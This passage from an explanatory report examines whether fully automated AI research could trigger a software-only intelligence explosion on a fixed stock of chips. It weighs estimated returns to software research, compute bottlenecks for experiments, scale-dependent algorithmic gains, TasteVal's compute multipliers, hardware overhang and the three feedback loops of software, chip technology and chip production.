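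| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Running language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but they are weaker evidence than they look. The estimate for algorithms in general compares a typical improvement of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, although most programmers don't invent algorithms. Ho and Whitfill's figures in the table measure research input by the number of published papers. Most of the AI estimates also concern training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on how efficiently it runs its models.

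Eth and Davidson started from these figures and raised them, because they leave out new capabilities and improvements made after pretraining. Their best guess was an *r* of 1 to 4, which they cut to 0.5 to 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Houlden set out similar adjustments one by one:

| Adjustment | Resulting *r* |
|---|---|
| Start with computer vision | 1.4 |
| Double it, because better training gives smarter models as well as cheaper ones | 2.8 |
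| Add fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding | 4 |
| Allow for scarce compute for experiments | 3 |
| Remove gains that came from working at ever larger scales | 1.7 |
| Allow for easy improvements that researchers will find before full automation | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden chose the doubling in the second row by weighing small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, against studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Without the doubling, the same steps would give a final *r* of about 0.6. The case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on how much making AI researchers smarter helps research, compared with adding more of them.

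Tadepalli avoids this conversion by requiring that efficiency and capability each improve fast enough. Improving efficiency alone fails because the tasks that only humans can do eventually limit the pace of everything else. If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same compute has to be spread across more tasks, and the number of AI researchers doesn't grow.

To measure capability, Tadepalli uses a trend from METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit. METR tracks how long a skilled human needs for the software and research tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only humans could do until then, and attributes 46% of the trend to software. The resulting returns for capability are 3.45, well above the threshold of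 1, compared with 1.07 for efficiency.

When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion followed in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, and the model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of cases with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

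### How much progress might fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after AI has fully automated AI research, with the amount of compute held constant. They draw four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| *r* at full automation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
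| *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

To estimate the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden imagine a company replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI researchers that think 30 times as fast. This would multiply research labour by 900, but progress would speed up much less. Five AI researchers surveyed guessed about 5× for AI progress as a whole, which would mean about 10× for software. When asked about separate sources of improvement, they gave answers that implied 28×. A simple growth model gave 15×. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8× because earlier AI would already have found some of the easiest improvements.

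The simulation then moves forward one software doubling at a time. Each doubling lowers *r* by the same amount, and *r* reaches zero at the limit of software. With every input at its median, *r* falls below 1 when software is a sixth of the way to that limit, so progress starts very fast, accelerates for a while and then slows down.

| AI progress at the recent rate | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
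|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently supplied half of overall AI progress. Achieving three years of overall progress through software alone therefore takes six years' worth of software progress, and achieving ten years takes 20.

Acceleration affects the simulation's four-month results more than its one-year results. Three years of progress in one year requires an average software pace of 6×, and ten years requires 20×. In the assumed range, the initial speed-up has a 60% chance of being at least 6× and a 17% chance of being at least 20×. If software kept its initial pace all year, the chances of these outcomes would therefore be almost the same as in the simulation. Three years of progress in four months requires an average pace of 18×. The initial speed-up is that high in only 21% of cases,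 but the simulation produces that much progress in 41%. Ten years in four months requires 60×, which is above the assumed range, so it is possible only if software progress accelerates.

The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rises to 32% in a version of the model where AI gradually speeds up research. Davidson and Houlden attribute the increase to the higher *r* and greater distance to the limits that they use because this version starts earlier. They call the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

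### The limits of software efficiency

Davidson and Houlden think training could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient (a million to 10 quadrillion times) after full automation. They reach this range in two steps, using the human brain as a reference point.

A person's lifetime of learning is estimated to take the equivalent of about 10²⁴ FLOP. If developers train the first fully automated AI researcher with about 10²⁸ FLOP, it will have learned about 10,000 times less efficiently than a human. Because both figures are uncertain, the estimated gap ranges from 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

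The second step is to estimate how far human learning is from the best possible learning. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data by age 30, counting one piece per second. Language-model developers would use about 20 pieces of data per model parameter. At that ratio, training could match the brain with about 30,000 times less compute. Davidson and Houlden expect further gains from better teaching material and from algorithms free of the brain's physical constraints. Their individual estimates total 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, but they lower the upper end to 10 in case they counted some gains twice.

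This is the most speculative part of the model. Counting what a brain takes in as one piece of data per second is arbitrary, and a rule for language models may not apply to brains at all. Actual gains have been much smaller. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that by 2026, matching GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took 700 times less training, a reduction of just under three orders of magnitude. But that measures how much less training developers need to reproduce an old ability, whereas Davidson and Houlden ask how capable a model developers could train with a fixed amount of compute. There could be much more room to improve the second than the first.

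Davidson and Houlden's range also matters for how long an explosion would last. They cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that one could continue for more than one order of magnitude of software progress. Davidson and Houlden expect at least several orders of magnitude.

### Reasons to expect lower returns

Returns may get worse sooner than the simulation assumes. Tadepalli notes that AI developers have already used up some of the easiest gains, such as those from removing duplicated text from training data and balancing a model's size against the amount of data. Some techniques can also only improve performance by a limited amount. If a program already uses a chip at half its maximum speed, better code can at most double the program's speed.

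Progress could also accelerate briefly and then stall, because AI might improve only part of the process. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system with two necessary steps, only one of which AI can improve. If each step uses half the compute, making the improvable step a million times as efficient only doubles the efficiency of the whole system. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes little compute, as in making a program run faster, and less where each test takes a lot, as in designing new model architectures.

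A more basic problem is that past software gains may have depended on growing compute, as the transformer's greater advantage at larger scale suggests. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a better algorithm adds nothing beyond a certain point unless training compute grows too. Estimates from the past would then show high returns, but progress would stop soon after compute stopped growing. Or possibly researchers looked for algorithms suited to larger computers because they knew larger computers were coming, and would have found other improvements if the stock of chips had been fixed. Existing data can't distinguish between these explanations.

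The standard model may also break down at very high speeds. Economists developed it for whole economies, in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill point out that it predicts unlimited progress in five minutes if enough researchers work at once. In reality, the researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

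There are also reasons to expect higher returns. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining. They also share Tadepalli's doubt that many weak researchers can replace a strong one. If they can't, counting AI researchers understates what a more capable model adds.

Cunningham and colleagues test whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. With an *r* of 1, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for the feedback to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. Cunningham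 and colleagues think this figure is very likely too high, but even if it is right, the gain is only about 9% per point.

This suggests that AI research was not yet accelerating on its own, but the margin is small. The calculation assumes that software efficiency improves 3× a year. If it improves 10× a year, as Ho guesses, and research input grows at the same rate as before, *r* rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the reported gain. The gain per point is also probably rising. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development that AI did with only broad human oversight rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

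### Quick spread and high returns

Software can spread quickly without software research having high returns, and vice versa, though the two claims are easy to confuse. The first is about how long researchers wait to use an improvement after finding it, and the second is about how much work it takes to find the next one.

Suppose research starts at a pace that would double software efficiency in one month if AI researchers could use every improvement immediately. The table shows the resulting efficiency of the software in use under high and low returns, with and without a one-year delay.

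| | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Low returns (*r* = 0.5), no delay | 13× | 25× |
| High returns (*r* = 2), one-year delay | 1× | 20× |
| Low returns (*r* = 0.5), one-year delay | 1× | 5× |
| High returns (*r* = 2), no delay | Unlimited after 3.4 months | Unlimited |

With low returns and no delay, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so there is no explosion. But software still improves 13-fold in the first year, when a new chip design with a one-year lag adds nothing. Software can therefore contribute more than new chips during the hardware lag even if *r* is well below 1, provided automation increases research enough at the start.

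With high returns and a one-year delay, researchers make discoveries quickly but can't use any of them for the first year. The discoveries they make in that year make software 20 times as efficient by the end of the second. Chips are closer to this case, because chip research has high returns but takes a long time to benefit anyone.

An explosion within months requires both high returns to software research and improvements that spread quickly. The evidence that they would spread quickly is fairly strong, because developers already update their models within months and their scaffolding within days. It is much less certain whether *r* would stay above 1 on a fixed stock of chips, and faster updates would not raise *r*.

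## Whether a fixed stock of chips allows enough experiments

A better algorithm can run on existing chips, but researchers may need a lot of computation to find it. They usually can't tell from theory whether a change to a model's architecture or training data will help, so they train models with and without the change and compare the results. If AI multiplied the number of researchers while the stock of chips stayed the same, the new researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

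Experiments already use most research computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on the final training runs of models it released. Chinese companies seem to have similar ratios. An automated laboratory would also have to run its AI researchers on chips that it could otherwise use for experiments.

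Scarce compute could limit software progress in two ways. Researchers might not be able to run enough experiments to keep making discoveries, or they might make discoveries that help only in training runs larger than their chips allow. Either would undermine the premise that software can keep improving on existing chips.

### More researchers on the same chips

The benefit of adding researchers without adding chips depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. Bricklayers and bricklaying machines are substitutes, because a builder who is short of one can use more of the other. Bricks are a complement to bricklayers, because a hundred bricklayers with one pallet can't build much more than two could.

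Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard economic formula that covers both cases:

*F* = [*γK*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) + (1 − *γ*)*L*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1))

*F* is effective research effort, *K* is the compute available for research, *L* is cognitive labour from humans or AI, and *γ* is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When *σ* is 0, only more of the scarcer input increases *F*. When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1 − *γ*).

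Suppose compute (*K*) and labour (*L*) both start at 1 and have equal weight, and automation then multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays fixed. If *σ* is 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1 ÷ (0.5/*K* + 0.5/*L*). This gives 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98, so a hundredfold increase in labour doesn't quite double research effort. The table shows how much this depends on *σ*.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 100× labour | Effort with 10,000× labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
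|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.98× | 2× | 2× |
| 0.75 | 4.5× | 7× | 8× |
| 1 | 10× | 100× | None |
| 2.58 | 35× | 3,200× | None |

The result also depends on the relative weights of compute and labour. If compute gets two thirds of the weight, as in Ho and Whitfill's central estimate, and *σ* is 1, then 100 times the labour gives only 4.6 times the effort.

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort, however many AI researchers a developer runs. Whitfill and Wu conclude that software progress could then explode only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that a fixed human staff would also produce an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can make up for any shortage of compute, and whether progress explodes depends on the returns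 to software research, *r*.

Software can keep improving even if a fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on research effort. If the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute is 0.75, effort could rise up to eightfold, and software might improve several times as fast as before, at least until ideas got harder to find. Even if the recent pace only doubled, software would improve ninefold during a one-year hardware lag. The need for both labor and compute can therefore rule out an explosion and still leave software well ahead of new chip designs.

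### Cheaper experiments

The formula counts raw compute, but better software can reduce the compute an experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model, it also halves the compute needed to test ideas on models of that kind. Forethought gives this as a reason to think a fixed stock of chips might not prevent an explosion.

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* makes the same point with a counting argument. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as many experiments as the last, because the easy ideas have been used up, but each experiment needs half as much compute. Each doubling then takes the same total compute. The table starts with 1,000 experiments that use one unit of compute each, and also shows what happens if the compute per experiment doesn't fall.

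| Doubling of efficiency | Experiments | Compute if the cost of each halves | Compute if the cost of each stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2nd | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 3rd | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 4th | 8,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 5th | 16,000 | 1,000 | 16,000 |

If the developer has 1,000 units of experiment compute a month, it finishes all five doublings in five months when the compute needed per experiment falls, but needs 31 months when it doesn't.

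An *r* of 1 means that each doubling takes twice as many experiments as the last. If the compute needed per experiment halves with each doubling, the condition for acceleration is still an *r* above 1, and experiments add no further obstacle. If the compute per experiment stays the same, the total compute needed for each doubling grows by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). This factor is above 1 for any *r*, so progress always slows down. With an *r* of 1.25, five doublings would take 20 months if the compute per experiment stays the same, compared with 3.9 months if it halves.

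Better algorithms don't reduce the chip time an experiment takes if researchers have to run it at the scale of the largest models. Suppose a developer's final training run takes a million chip-days, and it has three million chip-days a year for research, enough for three full-size tests. Researchers then double the efficiency of training. If the developer keeps putting a million chip-days into its final runs to get a better model, a full-size test still takes a million chip-days, and the developer can still run only three a year. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms raise the effective compute of research and of final training by the same proportion, so the ratio between them doesn't change.

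The developer could use smaller final runs instead, but its models would then improve less.

Some experiments clearly need to be run at large scale. In the Epoch AI review, Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, training a model to reason would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but became very valuable with models of GPT-4's size. Still, researchers can presumably reject most bad ideas in small tests and save large tests for the ideas that survive. The compute needed for a doubling therefore probably lies between the figures in the table's two columns, and moves towards the higher one as full-size tests take up more of the compute budget.

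### Evidence from what companies buy

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If compute can easily replace labour, a company should use much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheap relative to wages. Their model gives

ln(compute per employee) = *σ* × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

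so if wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and companies use 2% more compute per employee, *σ* is 2. The estimate from their data was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. A shortage of chips would then be a fairly mild problem for AI researchers.

They then repeated the analysis, replacing raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which they calculated by dividing its research compute by its training compute. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more near-frontier experiments.

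The two versions disagree because computation has become cheaper while frontier experiments have become more expensive. If computation becomes 1.5 times cheaper each year but the largest training runs use four times as much of it, a test at the largest scale becomes about 2.7 times more expensive each year. AI companies have been spending a growing share of their budgets on compute. If raw compute is the relevant input, their spending has shifted toward something that got cheaper, as it would if compute could replace staff. But if the relevant input is frontier experiments, companies have spent more on them even though their price rose faster than wages, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

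The data don't show which version is right, and neither estimate is very reliable, since there were only 27 observations, each of one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. A constant error in that fraction wouldn't distort the estimates, but an error that grew or shrank over time would. The assumption is a particular problem for the second version, because it means that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure of 90%, which would make experiment compute nine times the compute of final training runs rather than a third of it, although the two sources may define training differently.

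The favourable estimate also depends on the data and method used. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices in another way. The lower figure is below the threshold of 1, but not reliably different from it. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies could get much better evidence by giving their own teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

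Even a good estimate from past data might not hold after automation. Compute per employee at the companies in the data varied only within the range that human hiring allowed, and a hundredfold increase in labour would push it far outside that range.

### Gains that depend on scale

Even if AI researchers could run all the experiments they wanted, their best algorithms might do little for training runs of a fixed size, because some algorithms help more when training uses more compute.

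Davidson compared the chess programs Fritz, from 1998, and Stockfish, from 2021. Stockfish was about 100 times as efficient as Fritz at 1998 compute levels (6.6 doublings), but about 500 times as efficient at recent levels (9 doublings). If computers had stopped improving in 1998 and programmers had written Stockfish anyway, they would have achieved about three quarters of the doublings. Reducing a measured *r* of 1.6 by the same proportion would give 1.2, still above the threshold for acceleration.

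Language models may depend much more on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most made less than a twofold difference. All the changes since the older LSTM design together gave a gain of 7.9×, while multiplying their separate gains gave 21.7×, so their benefits partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for innovations they didn't test, including better data, brought the total to about 76×.

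Much of the rest could come from the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gains by extrapolating that advantage to the training runs of 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute | Does the gain depend on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× | Yes |
| A better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× | Yes |
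| Other changes they included | 2.6× | No |
| All together | About 3,360× | Mostly |

On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what would have happened if compute had stopped growing in 2012. Frontier training runs grew by about seven orders of magnitude over the period, so the smallest runs in the study are similar to the largest of 2012. Gains of 76× and 22,000× are 6.2 and 14.4 doublings respectively. Researchers on a fixed stock of chips would have achieved about 43% of the measured doublings, and a measured *r* of 2 would fall to 0.87. But Whitfill has argued that the estimate of 22,000× may be ten times too high, which would raise the share to 56% and *r* to 1.1. Davidson and Houlden's own correction for scale lowers their estimate from 3 to 1.7, or 57% of its original value. That is close to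 the 56% based on Whitfill's argument, and a larger reduction than the chess comparison would suggest.

Scale also affects whether software has been improving faster than chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that with 10¹⁶ FLOP of training compute, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold, whereas chips following Moore's law would have become 32 times as good in ten years. A developer that never increased its compute might have gained less from better algorithms than from better chips.

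The choice of comparison can make AI software seem to progress even when nobody has discovered anything new. A modern mixture-of-experts transformer, which uses only part of the model for each word, becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM as training runs grow, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2×. The yearly gain over the LSTM comes entirely from using the same design in larger runs, and it would end if the runs stopped growing.

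This evidence has other serious weaknesses besides the long extrapolation. Developers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The study also stops at 2023 and excludes the training that teaches models to reason. Ho notes that AI capabilities improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. If AI researchers could keep making better training data and practice tasks for models, the limit from scale might matter much less.

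In Cunningham and colleagues' extreme example of dependence on scale, capability is *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, and raising *A* further has no effect. But a laboratory that knew *T* would stay at 100 could search for different algorithms, as academic groups with few chips already do to some extent.

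Ho doubts that this would be easy, because if it were, somebody would probably have found such algorithms already. But the companies with the most researchers had little reason to look while they could count on a larger training run every year. It seems reasonable to expect that changing direction would recover some of the lost progress, but there is no good estimate of how much.

### Getting more from each experiment

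Researchers can also save compute by running smaller tests, stopping unpromising ones early, or choosing better ones. If results from tests at a thousandth of the frontier scale reliably predicted results at full scale, a developer could run 1,000 times as many. A researcher who stops nine out of ten equally large experiments a tenth of the way through uses 19% of the compute needed to finish all ten.

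But a single improvement of this kind isn't enough for an explosion. Whitfill and Wu show that extrapolating from tests that are smaller by a fixed factor speeds up research but doesn't change the condition for an explosion. If the number of experiments needed keeps rising while each frontier-scale test still takes the same amount of compute, AI researchers have to keep learning more from each unit of compute.

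*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability directly by giving AI models eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or adapting an existing model. The model under test planned the experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, and it was the same agent in every attempt so that coding skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computation on one H100 chip.

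Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was compared with the best human attempt at each task. The 24 human experts worked through the same coding agent as the model but could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. If the best human attempt needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needed 10, the model's compute multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert's.

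For these tasks, replacing the best human with Opus 5.5 therefore had about the same effect as making the chip 2.3 times as fast. This supports the reply that better-chosen experiments can partly replace compute, but so far the gain is modest. The multiplier has risen about 85-fold since GPT-4, mostly because earlier models were far worse than people. A laboratory with excellent human researchers benefits only from the rise above 1, the level at which a model matches the best human.

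The multiplier's rate of improvement matters more for the argument. Since December 2025 the multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. It has doubled with each 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates imply that doubling software efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points if training compute stays fixed. Together, the two figures imply that each doubling of software efficiency would make experiments about 1.97 times as informative per unit of compute.

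That would be almost exactly enough for Davidson's counting argument to hold. If each software doubling takes twice as many experiments as the last and full-size tests don't come to need less compute, AI researchers can keep progress almost steady by getting nearly twice as much from each unit of compute with each doubling. But the calculation relies on a steep trend that began less than a year before the study. At the slow end of the trend's 95% interval, they would get about 1.4 times as much with each doubling, and at the rate before December 2025, only about 1.2 times as much.

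Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. This raised the model's estimate of the chance that better research judgement alone would keep progress accelerating from 51% to 88%, and moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts, because the results are based on the assumption that research at frontier laboratories improves at the same rate as performance on the study's tasks.

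This assumption is hard to justify, especially for large-scale experiments. All the TasteVal tasks fit on one chip, and scoring an answer usually took less than ten minutes. The benchmark therefore can't show whether AI is good at predicting the results of a training run on 100,000 chips, where the objection is strongest. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant, and the human experts had been given the scoring method. Still, researchers at the frontier often have to work out for themselves how to measure progress.

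TasteVal gives weaker support to the idea that AI researchers could save compute by thinking more. A version of Opus 5.0 that had to think at length between experiments was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the ordinary version but cost 53% more to run. The 95% interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking could have had no effect on efficiency. This version often wrote down numerical predictions before an experiment and set conditions for stopping it, both of which early stopping requires.

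Other models seem to waste compute in ways that good human researchers avoid. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check this. It also tended to combine several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea halfway unless the code had a bug. These weaknesses lower the current multiplier but also suggest that models still have easy ways to improve.

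Models have improved more slowly at predicting results, which would let researchers skip some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models had closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the score wouldn't change and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, models wouldn't close 90% of the gap until October 2030.

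There is also little sign yet that AI can supply fundamentally new ideas to test. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 solutions by AI models and found none with a major component that wasn't already in the literature. The human experts produced none either, so the reason may lie more in the tasks than in AI. But the quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration, while the compute they need to reach a given result has fallen much faster.

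Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a test by METR, in which an AI agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agent found cheap improvements at first, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending on AI and chips. Human contributors kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agent's result comes from a single run, but it suggests that AI agents doing research can run out of good ideas before compute.

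TasteVal gives the model a problem to solve, so it doesn't test whether the model can choose what to study. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a benchmark of 92 comparisons between proposals for AI safety research. It estimated that human researchers would agree with the benchmark's preferred proposal 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If a laboratory used its AI to choose research directions, poor choices might therefore waste some of the compute that the AI saved by designing better experiments.

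### How much the objections lower the odds

In 2023 Davidson estimated the probability of a software-only explosion at about 85% before allowing for the limits on experiments and the dependence on scale, and at about 65% after. He took these objections seriously but thought AI researchers would probably get round them.

The evidence since 2023 is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that dependence on scale is more serious for language models than it was for chess. Whitfill and Wu's estimates are compatible with almost any answer about experiments. TasteVal shows that AI can already use experiment compute better than skilled people on small tasks. These results seem to justify a probability somewhat below 65%, because the one clearly encouraging result comes from small tasks, where chips are least scarce.

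Ho is more sceptical. He expects strong compute bottlenecks and leans against expecting an extreme acceleration, although he thinks automation would definitely speed up AI progress. He puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year at about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues also list compute bottlenecks among the best evidence against self-sustaining acceleration.

Erdil and Barnett are more sceptical still, doubting any gain beyond tenfold. Strong complements would produce such a limit. How much a tenfold limit would matter depends on the normal pace of software progress. At 3× a year, a tenfold gain normally takes about two years, so automation could still compress two years of progress into a single hardware lag. At Ho's estimate of 10× a year, a tenfold gain would be only one year's normal progress.

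## How software and hardware gains combine, and who holds the chips

The more chips there are when AI takes over research, the more effective compute each later software gain adds. Doubling software efficiency on the equivalent of 20 million H100s adds as much effective compute as another 20 million H100s would, and doubling it on 200 million adds ten times as much. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. At that rate, if AI took over research two years later, it would start with about 11 times as much computing power, enough to run 11 times as many copies of the same AI researcher.

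### Hardware overhang

This idea goes back at least to *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), which examined a popular argument for expecting human-level AI before 2060. The argument was that computers as powerful as the human brain would become cheap within a few decades, and programmers would make them intelligent within two decades after that. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), a summary of Shulman and Sandberg's talk, notes that critics usually attack the second step, because people could have fast computers without knowing how to program intelligence.

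In Sandberg's analysis, if hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI appears as soon as a large project can afford to run it. The project has little computing power left for extra copies, so further growth depends on new hardware. If software is the limit, computers keep improving long after they are powerful enough to run human-level AI. When someone finds the right software, there is a hardware overhang, meaning more chips than the earlier software could exploit, and the project can immediately run many copies or very fast ones.

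Suppose a project's computers become powerful enough to run one human-level AI, but researchers need another five years to find the software. If computing power doubles every two years in the meantime, the project can run about six copies as soon as the software is ready. If it grows 3.3× a year, the project can run about 390.

Sandberg concludes that an early takeoff would start gently and a late one would be sharp. He suspected that software was the limit, because hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but AI had not improved as radically. Many discoveries also depend on earlier ones, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 working for ten. Salamon (2011) similarly argued that if software is the limit, there may be enough hardware to run the first human-level AI at far more than human speed.

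Current AI doesn't quite fit either of Sandberg's cases. As in the hardware-limited case, developers spend close to what they can afford, but they spend it on training, which takes vastly more computation than running one copy. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips that trained a frontier model can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Even an early takeoff would therefore begin with a large overhang. But abilities have risen fairly steadily as compute has grown. That gives more warning than Sandberg's late case, in which a breakthrough follows decades of disappointment.

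### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes three feedback loops through which better AI could lead to still better AI. AI could improve software, design better chips, or build more chips with the help of robots. The table gives their rough estimates of the chance that each loop, once fully automated, would keep accelerating without the other two, and of how far each could go before reaching physical limits.

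| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of accelerating alone | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI developers | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²× |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers, chipmakers and their equipment suppliers | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | 10⁶× |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining the materials | Years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵× with energy captured on Earth |

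Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to automate the loops in the order the table lists them. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can record their own staff at work and train models on the recordings. Chip research is more varied. Much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at companies that don't develop AI, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Chip production also needs capable robots, and robotics has been a relatively slow-moving area of AI.

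There are three likely types of intelligence explosion, since the earlier loops would keep running when the later ones start. A software intelligence explosion needs only the first loop. An AI-technology explosion, as Forethought calls it, combines software with chip technology, and a full-stack explosion uses all three loops. The estimated chance of acceleration rises from 50% for software alone to 75% for the first two loops together and 90% for all three. These estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

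The software and hardware loops can accelerate together even if neither would alone. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative research produces only 0.6 doublings of software efficiency, and that chip research has equally poor returns. Either loop alone would then slow down. But effective compute is the product of software and hardware gains, so doubling the research in both fields produces 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 doublings of effective compute, enough to run more than twice as many AI researchers. The hardware lag would slow this acceleration but not prevent it.

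Returns to chip research have been much higher, at about 5. AI can supply only the cognitive part of that research. If physical equipment stays fixed and accounts for 30% of the input, as in the Full Takeoff Model, the returns fall to about 3.5. Returns will fall further as chips approach physical limits, but they could fall by two thirds and still be above the threshold of 1. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate for software is 1.2, so a fairly small error could mean the true value is below 1. The evidence for the chip loop is also stronger, because chip prices and speeds are public, while researchers can only estimate software progress indirectly.

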